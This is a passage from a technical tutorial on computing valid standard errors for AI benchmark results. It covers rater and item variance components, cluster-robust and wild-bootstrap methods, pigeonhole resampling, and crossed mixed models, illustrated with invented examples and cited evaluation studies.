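and too narrow when the inequality goes the other way. Evaluators with rough values from an earlier study can check this before collecting any scores. In the invented example the left side is 0.080 and the right side is 0.348, so the naive bar is too narrow, mostly because 100 items do nothing to average out a rater's preference for one model.

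When a program checks each answer, as in most coding benchmarks, there are no rater components and each item gives one score per model. The right side is then zero, so the naive bar is always too wide. With the same item, model-item and residual components, it is 0.062 when it should be 0.051. With a single LLM judge, the naive bar is too wide for a claim about that judge's verdicts, but it can be too narrow for a claim about judges like it. In our example, it is 0.063 for the second claim when it should be 0.081.

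When a naive interval is too narrow, collecting more items makes its coverage worse. In the example, a naive 95 percent interval for one model's score has about a 51 percent chance of covering the true value with 100 items and a 20 percent chance with 1,000. For a difference between two models, coverage falls from 81 to 45 percent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found the same pattern in Chatbot Arena data. Naive intervals covered the true value less often as the sample grew, while intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and prompt kept 95 percent coverage.

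A benchmark can rank agents reliably even when its absolute scores are very unreliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* calculated the generalizability coefficient, which applies to rankings, and the dependability coefficient, which applies to absolute scores, for nine agent benchmarks. The dependability coefficient was lower on all nine. On several, it stayed near zero as tasks were added, even though the generalizability coefficient rose. Those benchmarks would be little help to a company that requires an agent to reach a fixed score before release.

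### These models or models in general

The slope's standard error of 0.044 applies to a claim about five particular models: how fast their scores rose with release date, allowing for the luck of the items and raters. Many readers want to know how fast models in general are improving. The five are then a sample, and some will lie above the underlying trend and some below it for reasons unrelated to measurement, such as a developer's budget. This scatter has its own variance, which we add to the relative error:

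variance of the slope = (relative + scatter) / Σ(t − t̄)²

If the models' scatter around the trend line has a variance of 0.002, the standard error of the slope rises from 0.044 to 0.072 per year. More items and raters cannot bring it below 0.057, because they reduce measurement error but not the scatter of the five models. Spreading the models over two years instead of one would halve the standard error from 0.072 to 0.036.

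An ordinary regression through the five published averages estimates the wider error without requiring estimates of the variance components. The shared effects move the whole line up or down, while the interactions and the scatter move individual points off it. But five points leave only three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96. If scores rose by 0.23 a year, which would account for the rest of the model variance in the example, the interval for the yearly rise would run from about zero to 0.45.

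Regression cannot detect a rater preference that grows with release date. Suppose some raters favour the style of newer models, so that the slope varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.05 per year. With four raters, this adds 0.0006 to the slope's variance, which is otherwise 0.0051. With one rater, it adds 0.0025. Evaluating more models doesn't reduce this added variance, and it doesn't show up in the scatter around the line because the preference changes the line's slope.

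Comparisons between groups of models involve the same choice. If five open-weight models trail five closed ones, the standard error of the gap is 0.022 for those ten models. For open and closed models in general, it is 0.067 if models within each group vary as much as in the original example. The larger figure also assumes that the models are drawn independently. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* treats its 54 models as a sample of frontier models, but it counts one base model run at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. Such variants will often lie on the same side of a trend line, so they provide less information than two unrelated models would.

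Anyone who extends a trend to future models, as forecasters do with METR's time horizons, needs the standard error that includes models' scatter around the trend. A forecast for a single future model is even less certain, because that model will also deviate from the trend.

### A model-repository component

So far we have treated the 100 items as independent draws. Suppose instead that they come about equally from three repositories, and that each model is a little better in some repositories than in others. A model-repository component of 0.003 adds 0.003/3 = 0.0010 to the relative error variance, raising it from 0.0012 to 0.0022. That is twice the contribution of the much larger model-item component, 0.050/100 = 0.0005, because there are 100 items but only three repositories.

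| Estimand | SE without the component | SE with it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two models | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Slope per year, these five models | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| Slope per year, models in general | 0.072 | 0.082 |

This component is an interaction, so pairing the models on the same repositories does not remove it. Doubling the number of items lowers the standard error of the difference only from 0.066 to 0.061. Repository difficulty shared by all models cancels from all three rows, although it would add to the error of a single score.

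The component can also make a naive error bar that was too wide become too narrow. With automatic scoring, the naive bar is 0.062, and the correct value without the component is 0.051. Including the component, with three repositories, raises the correct value to 0.068. Readers who want to know only about those three repositories can leave the component out and use the smaller figures.

### When shared effects do not cancel

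The cancellation requires every model to be evaluated under the same conditions with the same weights. If each model has its own panel of four raters, the standard error of a difference rises from 0.049 to 0.086, because one panel may be stricter than the other. If the items differ as well, it rises to 0.093, which is what the unpaired formula gives when it combines two correct single-model standard errors. A reader who subtracts one developer's published score from another's may unknowingly be comparing models that had different raters or items.

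Missing scores cause a milder version of the same problem. If model B has no scores on 20 of the 100 items, chosen at random, the standard error of the difference rises only to 0.052. If one of the four raters never scores model B, it rises to 0.059. But scores are often not missing at random. An agent that ran out of time on the hardest tasks is scored only on the easier ones, so its average is too high, and no standard error accounts for that bias. Restricting the comparison to items that both models completed restores the cancellation, but the claim then covers only those items.

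*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how much the generalizability coefficient can depend on the handling of one missing result. Gemini 3 Pro had no usable result on a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The coefficient was 0.25 when Gemini 3 Pro was dropped, 0.58 when the benchmark was dropped, and 0.37 when both were kept and the statistical model was fitted by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). All three intervals start at zero, so we can't tell from these data which estimate is closest to the true value.

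Public leaderboards have much larger gaps in coverage. In the main data set of *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark. On the log-odds scale, where a pass probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), the standard deviation was 2.45 among benchmarks and 0.78 among models. If two models' averages cover different benchmarks, the difference between those averages may therefore depend more on the benchmarks than on the models.

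Some evaluators report a ratio, dividing each model's score by a baseline's. If a model scores 0.60 and the baseline 0.50, the ratio is 1.20, but easier items that add 0.05 to both scores reduce it to 1.18. When errors are small, the ratio's error is approximately a weighted sum of the two scores' errors, with weights 1/b for the model and −θ/b for the baseline, where b is the baseline's score and θ is the ratio. These weights add up to zero, so shared effects cancel, only when the two scores are equal. Shared effects make up about 4 percent of the ratio's error variance at 0.60 against 0.50, and about a third at 0.80 against 0.40.

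The choice of scale matters for pass rates as well. Suppose model B is one unit better than model A in log-odds on every item. If A passes an item half the time, B passes it 73 percent of the time, a gap of 23 points. If A passes an item 5 percent of the time, B passes it 13 percent of the time, a gap of 8 points. The gap in pass rates therefore varies with item difficulty, which appears as a model-item interaction even though there is none in log-odds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* fitted both kinds of model to SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which every model scored below 10 percent. The model-item interaction accounted for 12.3 percent of the variance on the pass-rate scale and 3.5 percent on the log-odds scale. A standard error computed from paired differences in pass rates already includes this effect, but variance components estimated on one scale can't be used to predict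 errors on the other.

### Participants who met both conditions

In experiments with people, the two conditions often share some participants but not all. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed recorded games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and rely on hints. People played with one of several AI partners. The cards they played failed 14.4 percent of the time with Full, an agent that chooses hints by reasoning about intent, and 34.4 percent of the time with Outer, which does not reason about intent.

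The z for this 20-point difference depends heavily on how one treats the participants:

| Assumption | z |
|---|---|
| Every play is independent | −24.6 |
| Plays by one person are related, but the two conditions have different people | −6.3 |
| Plays by one person are related, within and across conditions | −17.5 |

The first value is calculated from the published failure rates and numbers of plays; the other two come from the paper. Of the 182 people who played with Full or Outer, 69 played with both, and they supplied 88 percent of the plays in each condition. Someone who makes more mistakes than average with both partners raises both failure rates, so they have little effect on the difference. The middle calculation ignores this covariance by adding the variances of the two conditions as if no one had played in both, which makes the standard error nearly three times too large. The joint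 calculation works out each person's net effect on the difference, then sums the squares of those effects.

The −17.5 needs caution because two people account for 73 percent of its variance and the effective number of participants is only 2.9, too few to rely on the normal distribution. A more conservative method, which recomputes the difference with each participant left out in turn, gives −13.5. Without the two heaviest players, the separate and joint calculations give −14.9 and −15.9, so most of the large change between the two calculations comes from those players. The difference between Full and Outer is well beyond chance in every version.

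For a level, allowing for shared players instead increases the standard error. In games between two humans, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. Fukushima and colleagues get a standard error of 0.34 points when they treat every play as independent, 0.84 when they group plays by the person who made them, and 1.18 when they group together all players linked by common games. With that last grouping, the widest of their 95 percent intervals runs from 23.1 to 29.2 points.

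## Cluster-robust standard errors and resampling

Fukushima and colleagues widened their Hanabi intervals without estimating how much players or games vary. They used what economists call *cluster-robust* standard errors. To compute one, an evaluator only needs to know which scores belong together in groups, called *clusters*. Scores within a cluster may be related in any way, but the method assumes that different clusters are independent.

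### Miller's clustered formula

For language-model tests, Miller writes the formula as a correction to the naive standard error:

clustered SE = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄) ]

The sum is over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster, where s and s′ are the two questions' scores, s̄ is the overall average score, and n is the number of questions. If the questions about one passage tend to be all right or all wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to the naive value. If all the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

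A nearly equivalent calculation is easy to do by hand. We add up the deviations from the average within each cluster, square each total, add the squares, divide by n² and take the square root. For Ruth and Omar's marks for model A, the deviations add up to 8 on the parser tasks and −8 on the web server tasks, so the standard error is √(128/64) = 1.41. The earlier figure for repositories in general was 2.00 because standard software multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, explains this factor. Miller's formula omits it, which hardly matters with 250 clusters but halves the variance with two.

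To compare two models, we apply the same calculation to their paired differences, so the result accounts for passages that suit one model better than the other.

In 2024, Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on DROP, RACE-H and MGSM. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

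| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Those ratios come from old models and may differ for current ones, but they show that the correction on ordinary benchmarks can range from negligible to threefold.

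### The design effect

The size of the correction depends on how large the clusters are and how similar the scores within each cluster are. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the correlation between two scores from the same cluster, which equals the cluster variance component divided by the total variance.

Suppose n scores with variance σ² fall into clusters of m. Each score has m − 1 partners, and its covariance with each of them is ICC × σ². Adding these covariances to the variances and dividing by n², as before, gives the variance of the average:

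[nσ² + n(m − 1) × ICC × σ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, the ratio of the correct variance to the naive one. Its square root is the corresponding ratio of standard errors.

When clusters differ in size, we replace m by the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. This is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen score. It exceeds the plain average cluster size because larger clusters contain more scores.

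Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks from 10 repositories, an ICC of 0.05 and a pass rate of 70 percent. The naive standard error is 2.0 percentage points.

| Tasks per repository | Size used in the formula | Design effect | SE (points) | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in each | 50 | 3.45 | 3.8 | 145 |
| 230 in one, 30 in each of the other nine | 122 | 7.05 | 5.4 | 71 |

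An ICC of 0.05 is too small to notice in a plot, yet it reduces the 500 tasks to the equivalent of at most 145 independent ones. Adding tasks from the same 10 repositories helps less and less, and with equal clusters that equivalent number cannot exceed G/ICC = 10/0.05 = 200.

We can also use the formula to estimate the ICC from Miller's ratios. MGSM has clusters of exactly ten, so its ratio of 1.88 implies an ICC of about 0.28. If all passages had the same number of questions, the ICC would be about 0.54 for DROP and 0.09 for RACE-H. Variation in the number of questions per passage would make both figures somewhat lower. RACE-H needs little correction because it has only three or four questions per passage and a model's answers to them are only weakly related.

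### When clustering is needed

Almost any grouping of tasks, whether by repository, programming language, author or year, shows some correlation. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision to cluster should depend on the study's design, not on correlation alone. In their view, researchers should cluster if they sampled whole clusters from a larger population of clusters or assigned a treatment to whole clusters. Otherwise they should not, even if clustering would change the standard error.

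Their example is a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by one unit in half of the clusters and lowers it by one in the other half, so its average effect is zero. They draw about 100,000 people at random and assign the treatment person by person. The clustered standard error is more than ten times the ordinary one. But over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95 percent intervals cover the true effect about 95 percent of the time, and the clustered ones cover it too often. All 100 clusters appear in every sample, so the selection of clusters adds no uncertainty.

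For benchmarks, the sampling rule amounts to the distinction between fixed and random facets. If a company draws tasks at random from all the repositories it maintains and wants to know how a model does on them, it has no reason to cluster by repository. It does have a reason if it wants to generalize to other repositories. If it tests 40 of its 50 repositories to estimate performance on all 50, the usual clustered error bar is too wide, because the formula assumes that the sampled clusters are a tiny fraction of the population.

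The assignment rule applies when conditions differ between clusters. Suppose engineers test a new scaffold on half of the repositories and the old one on the other half. They should cluster by repository even if they care only about those repositories, because a different split would have given a different result. If they run both scaffolds on every task, this reason to cluster no longer applies.

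MacKinnon and colleagues instead treat the data as one outcome of a random process that could have given each cluster a different shock, so correlated errors are themselves a reason to cluster. They discuss a rule of thumb of choosing the level of clustering that gives the largest standard error. Abadie and colleagues reject choosing a level by comparing standard errors, because the data can show whether clustering changes the standard error but not whether it is appropriate. Abadie and colleagues' approach seems better for benchmarks, since evaluators who use it must say which repositories a claim covers. The two approaches agree whenever the claim extends beyond the repositories tested.

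Evaluators who generalize across repositories should cluster by repository, not by task. This also covers the correlation among repeated attempts at one task, since all the attempts fall in the same repository. In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, clustering too finely produced many false positives, and more data from the same clusters made the problem worse. Clustering too coarsely made real effects harder to detect and, with few clusters, also caused some false positives.

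### Two-way clustering

One set of clusters is not enough when raters and items are crossed. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, handle this by combining three one-way calculations. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Miller of the previous formula.)

variance = variance clustered by item + variance clustered by rater − variance clustered by item and rater together

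The last term uses clusters of scores that share both the item and the rater. We subtract it because the first two terms both count those scores. If each combination of item and rater has only one score, this term is the naive variance.

The invented example with 100 items and 4 raters shows which sources of variance each method captures. The results are what each method would give on average for one model's score, with the G/(G − 1) correction applied to each term.

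| Clustered by | Variance | SE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0005 | 0.023 |
| Item | 0.0013 | 0.036 |
| Rater | 0.0032 | 0.057 |
| Item and rater | 0.0040 | 0.063 |
| Correct value | 0.0043 | 0.066 |

Clustering by item alone gives a standard error of 0.036, which is correct for a claim about only these four raters. An evaluator who does this treats the raters as fixed, perhaps without meaning to. Two-way clustering comes close to the correct standard error for raters in general without estimating any of the seven variance components, but individual estimates will vary widely because the rater term depends on only four totals.

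The subtraction can make the variance estimate negative. MacKinnon and colleagues mention dropping the last term as a remedy, which widens the error bar. The method extends to more facets, but the formula for three already has seven terms. The method also assumes that two scores sharing neither an item nor a rater are independent. If the items come from a few repositories, repository clusters should replace the item clusters.

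### Resampling nested data

In a *bootstrap*, an evaluator draws a new data set at random from the existing one, with replacement, and recomputes the result. After thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95 percent of them can be used as a confidence interval. The method is convenient for medians, ratios and fitted curves, whose standard errors have no simple formula. Miller considers it unnecessary for plain averages over many questions. Drawing individual scores repeats the naive mistake of treating them as independent.

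For nested data, the remedy is to resample whole clusters. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, did this for 2,160 customer-service conversations conducted by AI agents. The conversations came from only 90 tasks, each run 24 times with different models and safeguards. An LLM judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on 56.2 percent of them. When Im resampled tasks, the 95 percent interval ran from 49.6 to 62.7 percent. The formula for independent conversations would have given 54.1 to 58.3 percent, an interval less than a third as wide. The design effect is almost 10, which corresponds to an ICC of nearly 0.4.

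A *hierarchical bootstrap* draws repositories, then tasks within each chosen repository, and sometimes attempts within each task. METR uses this kind of bootstrap for its time horizons. It can count the same variation twice, because the repositories' averages already differ partly by which tasks they happen to contain, and redrawing the tasks adds that variation again.

Suppose there are 20 repositories with 10 tasks each, and the variance is 0.01 between repositories and 0.20 between tasks within a repository. The correct standard error is 0.039. Resampling only repositories gives 0.038 on average, while resampling both repositories and the tasks within them gives 0.048. This overestimate is smaller when most of the variation is between repositories. For a simple average, resampling only the top level is usually better. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, showed that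 even for data in a single set of groups, different ways of resampling can lead to drastically different conclusions.

### Resampling crossed data

When raters and items are crossed, resampling only one of them ignores the variation from sampling the other. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) describes a method that resamples both independently. For 100 items and 4 raters, each repetition draws 100 items and 4 raters with replacement and keeps the score for every drawn item-rater pair. If an item is drawn twice and a rater three times, that rater's score for that item appears six times. Preserving the pairing between models requires using the same draws for all of them.

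McCullagh had proved that no resampling scheme gives exactly the right variance for an average of crossed data, even in a complete table with equal variances. Owen showed that the pigeonhole bootstrap errs only slightly, and on the safe side, in large tables. In a complete table with R rows and C columns, where σ²(row), σ²(col) and σ²(e) are the variances of the row effects, the column effects and the residual, the approximate results are:

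| Method | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Correct | σ²(row)/R + σ²(col)/C + σ²(e)/RC |
| Drawing individual scores | [σ²(row) + σ²(col) + σ²(e)]/RC |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | σ²(row)/R + σ²(col)/C + 3σ²(e)/RC |

The residual counts three times because it contributes to the differences between row averages, the differences between column averages, and what remains. It is usually the smallest of the three terms because its divisor is RC. An evaluator could subtract twice the naive variance to remove the excess, but Owen notes that the result might be negative and suggests that a slightly wide interval may be preferable.

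Owen's method also works for tables with many missing entries. In the more than 100 million film ratings that Netflix released, a randomly chosen rating shares its film with about 56,200 ratings on average and its customer with about 646. Resampling individual ratings would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,200. These averages are the cluster sizes in the design effect.

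AI evaluations often have many items but few raters, in which case the pigeonhole bootstrap can understate the standard error instead of overstating it. Resampling G raters captures on average only (G − 1)/G of the variance between them, which is three quarters for a panel of four. In the running example, the pigeonhole standard error averages 0.062, below the correct 0.066. With 40 raters it would be 0.0380, slightly above the correct 0.0377.

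For more than two crossed facets, Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, give every level of each facet a random weight in each repetition. A score's weight is then the product of the weights for its item, rater and prompt. This method also tends to overestimate the variance mildly.

Menzel proved in *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions* that no procedure for the average of two-way clustered data works uniformly well. At any sample size, each procedure can be badly off for some data. The difficult cases have interactions between rows and columns but little or no variation in the row and column averages, and the overall average may then not follow a normal distribution. Benchmark items usually differ a lot in difficulty, so this should seldom affect one model's score. It could affect the difference between two similar models' scores,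 because subtracting them cancels the item difficulty they share.

### Too few clusters

Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points in one repository, 5 in another and 11 in a third, with hundreds of tasks in each. The average lead is 6 points. An evaluator who wants to generalize to other repositories might bootstrap these three, but there are only ten different combinations to draw. The chance of drawing the repository with the 2-point lead all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent, and the chance is the same for the one with the 11-point lead. An ordinary bootstrap interval cuts off only 2.5 percent at each end, so it runs from the lowest lead, 2 points, to the highest, 11.

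With only three repositories, the bootstrap interval excludes zero whenever the same model is ahead in all three. If neither model is better in general and each is equally likely to lead in any repository, this happens a quarter of the time, so a supposed 5 percent test has a 25 percent false positive rate. Running 10,000 repetitions instead of 1,000 doesn't help, because every repetition draws from the same three repositories.

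The simplest fix is to compute the standard error from the three leads and use the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The standard error is 2.6 points and the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from −5.4 to 17.4. This interval is exact if the leads are normally distributed across repositories and we weight the repositories equally. With unequal clusters, the appropriate degrees of freedom can be far below G − 1, and MacKinnon and colleagues describe several ways to estimate them.

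They recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap* for almost all clustered regressions, at least as a check. A paired comparison is the simplest case, because its regression has only a constant, the average lead. To test whether that lead could be zero, the procedure is:

1. Assume that the true lead is zero, so that each repository's observed lead is pure error.
2. Toss a coin for each repository and, if it lands tails, reverse the sign of every paired difference in it.
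3. Recompute the average lead and divide it by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat, and count how often the result is at least as far from zero as the original.

Every repetition includes all the repositories, with their actual sizes and internal correlations. This is the main advantage over drawing repositories at random, which may select the largest one three times or not at all. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator repeats the test for other assumed leads and keeps those the test does not reject.

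With three repositories there are only 2³ = 8 sign patterns. The original pattern and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/8 = 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six repositories, where the minimum is 2/64 ≈ 0.03. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the coin toss with a choice among six weights. This gives 6³ = 216 patterns and therefore finer p-values, although the evidence still comes from only three repositories.

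Im used a closely related test, with tasks as clusters, to see whether safeguards changed agents' behavior. For one model on retail tasks, the safeguards turned 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes. Treating those 21 changes as independent would give a p-value of 0.007. Reversing signs task by task gave a p-value of 0.030, which rose to 0.240 after correction for the study's eight tests. The apparent harm from the safeguards may well have been due to chance.

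No particular number of clusters guarantees a reliable standard error. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the usual standard error with the t distribution can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 dissimilar ones. In one simulation where a single cluster held half of the observations, tests at the 5 percent level gave false positives almost half the time, even with 201 clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues also report that a *jackknife* standard error, computed by leaving out each cluster in turn, tends to be more reliable. The same procedure shows whether a single repository is responsible for the result, which is worth checking on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories of very unequal size.

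### Small benchmarks

Intervals can also fail when the clusters are adequate but there are few questions. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent scores approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated pass/fail benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly from 0 to 1, simulated 200 data sets for each and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the 95 percent interval contained it 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent.

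When a model answers every question correctly, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero, which implies that the model could never fail. The bootstrap also gives a standard error of zero, because every resample scores 100 percent. Real models have had perfect scores on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions and a mathematics competition of 15. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate pass rate instead of the observed one. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 percent. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely gives almost the same range.

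In their clustered simulation, each cluster had its own pass rate, scattered around the model's overall rate. On small data sets, only the interval from a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster reached its stated coverage. The naive interval and Miller's clustered version both fell short. To fit the Bayesian model, they draw 10,000 pairs of values for the overall rate and the scatter, weight each pair by how well it predicts the number of correct answers in every cluster, and compute the interval from the weighted draws.

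Two features of this test favour the Bayesian model. Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of model they then fitted, although the model also did well when they changed the distribution of overall pass rates. The clustering was also very strong, with an average ICC of about 0.6 under their assumptions, higher than any Miller's ratios imply. They say they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, so they did not try the jackknife or the wild cluster bootstrap. The simulation shows that the plain clustered formula is inadequate for small benchmarks, but it does not rule out non-Bayesian alternatives.

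Intervals based on the t distribution help less with pass/fail data than they did with the three repositories, because an average over hundreds of tasks in one repository is much closer to normally distributed than a single pass or fail. When Bowyer and colleagues used t intervals to compare two models on separate small sets of questions, coverage improved, but the intervals could be more than 100 points wide.

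For independent questions, the choice of interval makes little practical difference beyond a few hundred questions unless the score is close to 0 or 100 percent. Miller regards the central limit theorem as adequate for any test with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree when there are thousands, but add that their alternatives take almost no extra effort and do no worse on large data sets, so evaluators needn't decide how large is large enough. For clustered questions, the number of clusters has to be large. MGSM has enough clusters with 250 problems, but a coding benchmark with thousands of tasks from a dozen repositories does not if its results are meant to apply to other repositories.

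## Crossed mixed models for pass rates and ratings

A clustered standard error allows for correlation within repositories without identifying its source. A *mixed model* is a regression with a separate term for each source. It has fixed effects, here an average score for each AI model, and random effects, which are deviations specific to particular items, raters or repositories. The software estimates the variance of each kind of deviation and uses those variances to compute the standard errors.

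### Writing the model down

Suppose several raters mark every model's solutions to tasks from several repositories. A full mixed model for their marks is

score = βₘ + g + i + r + mg + mi + mr + ir + e

Here βₘ is model m's long-run average, g is the effect of the repository, and the other letters have the same meanings as in generalizability theory. AI models are now fixed, as on a leaderboard. The usual software also assumes that each random effect follows a normal distribution around zero. In lme4, a widely used package for the language R, the same model is

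```
score ~ 0 + model + (1 | repo) + (1 | item) + (1 | rater)
      + (1 | repo:model) + (1 | item:model)
      + (1 | rater:model) + (1 | item:rater)
```

Each bracket adds a random shift for every level of whatever follows the bar.

| Term | What it allows for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| repo, item | Some repositories and tasks are hard for every model | A single score looks too precise |
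| rater | Some raters are strict with every model | A single score looks too precise |
| repo:model, item:model | A model suits some repositories or tasks better than others | A comparison looks too precise |
| rater:model | A rater favours one model | A comparison looks too precise |
| item:rater | A rater misreads the answer key for one question | A single score looks slightly too precise |

Statisticians call the shifts that affect every model equally *random intercepts*. The terms that include the model act as *random slopes*, which let the difference between models vary from one rater, task or repository to the next. Ruth and Omar have the same intercept, but their slopes shift model A's average lead of 0.5 by +1.0 and −1.0, respectively.

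Many tutorials write the rater terms as (1 + model | rater). That version estimates a variance for every model and a correlation for every pair of models, or 55 parameters for ten models. The version above estimates only two, for strictness and favouritism, so it is the only realistic choice with four raters. If a program scores a single attempt at each task, the item:model term has to be left in the residual, which does not harm a comparison.

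### Why comparisons need random slopes

Evaluators who know that items differ in difficulty often add only random intercepts. For the invented example with 100 items and 4 raters, we can calculate the results such a mixed model would give on average when used to compare two AI models.

| Method | SE of one model's score | SE of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Naive formula | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Random intercepts for items and raters | 0.062 | 0.024 |
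| Correct value | 0.066 | 0.049 |

With the intercepts, the error bar for a single score is nearly correct, but the error bar for the difference is worse than the naive formula's. The intercepts correctly remove the items' shared difficulty from the residual, but everything left over is then divided by 400, as if a rater's preference for one model were drawn independently for each of the 400 scores. If the two models were equally good, a test at the 5 percent level would find a significant difference about a third of the time.

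In a 2013 paper on language experiments, subtitled *Keep it maximal*, Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily made the general argument for including every random slope that the design supports. Judd, Westfall and Kenny had made a related case to social psychologists a year earlier, for experiments that show participants a sample of faces or words.

The main objection to maximal models is that the data are often insufficient to estimate them. The fitting procedure may fail to converge or may return a *singular fit*, in which it estimates some variance at zero or some correlation at exactly 1 or −1. Unneeded slopes also reduce power. Even if raters have no favourites, the estimated rater slope from a panel of four will be above zero about 40 percent of the time, making the interval wider than necessary.

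Both problems are real, but evaluators should drop the slopes for the comparison of interest last. They can first drop the correlations, as the lme4 formula above does, and then any interaction that does not involve the models. A variance estimate of zero from four raters is also weak evidence that raters in general do not favour particular models.

### Pass rates and ordered ratings

For pass/fail results, a logistic mixed model works with log-odds instead of scores. Its simplest form is

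ln(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

where P is the chance of passing. This is the Rasch model, the starting point of item response theory, which Marchenko, in *Bayesian binary item response theory models using bayesmh*, describes as relating the latent abilities of subjects to the items that measure them. A mixed model with fixed effects for AI models and random intercepts for items is therefore a Rasch model with random difficulties. It has the same gap as any intercepts-only model, because it assumes that a model's surprising failures are pure luck. With repeated attempts at each task, an item:model term can relax that assumption.

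The logistic formula has no residual variance to estimate. We can picture each attempt as having an unobserved performance, equal to ability minus difficulty plus luck, and passing if that performance is above zero. The formula follows if luck has a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, items account for 4/(4 + 3.29) = 55 percent of the variance in performance. For a model that passes half of its attempts, the same items account for only 39 percent of the variance in pass/fail outcomes.

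Few readers think in log-odds, so evaluators need to convert the results back to percentage points. The correct procedure is to predict each model's chance of passing on every item, average those chances for each model, and then subtract. Repeating this for many plausible values of the estimated effects gives an interval. Converting the advantage only for an item of average difficulty gives the wrong lead. If model B passes such an item half the time, a one-unit advantage in log-odds gives model A the 23-point lead calculated earlier. Averaged over items whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, A passes 65 percent and B 50 percent, so the lead is 15 points.

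Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, compared mixed models with methods that use no regression, on real and simulated benchmarks. When the mixed models were well specified, both approaches gave similar accuracy estimates, and the mixed models estimated uncertainty more efficiently. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes that mixed models rest on more assumptions but offer some ways to check them. Mixed models also estimate each item's difficulty, which can expose faulty questions.

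For ratings on a short scale, such as poor, fair and good, an ordinal model keeps the unobserved performance but estimates a threshold between each pair of neighbouring grades. It therefore does not assume that the step from poor to fair equals the step from fair to good. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on data of this kind, calls Miller's error-bar formulas "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because generalized linear models already handle nearly every variation of the problem. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's Gemini as a tutor, used mixed models (also called hierarchical regressions) because each expert had assessed each system several times.

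### Tasks that a model always passes or always fails

Logistic models can fail to give finite estimates when results are too consistent. If an AI model passes a task in all 13 attempts, a true pass rate of 99 percent makes that result 88 percent likely, and a rate of 99.9 percent makes it 99 percent likely. The likelihood keeps rising as the rate approaches 100 percent, so the best-fitting log-odds for the task are infinite. Statisticians call this problem *separation*.

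Repeated attempts at the same task usually had the same outcome in the code-review experiment in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026). Seven language models tried to correct 36 flawed R scripts. In one arm the reviewer's requests were a plain list, and in the other each comment quoted the code it concerned. Every model attempted every script 13 times in each arm. In 81.9 percent of the combinations of model, script and arm, either all the attempts were correct or none were.

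Lamberti therefore fitted a *linear probability model*, an ordinary linear mixed model with 1 for a correct run and 0 for an incorrect one:

chance of a correct run = (β₀ + u₀) + (β₁ + u₁) × arm

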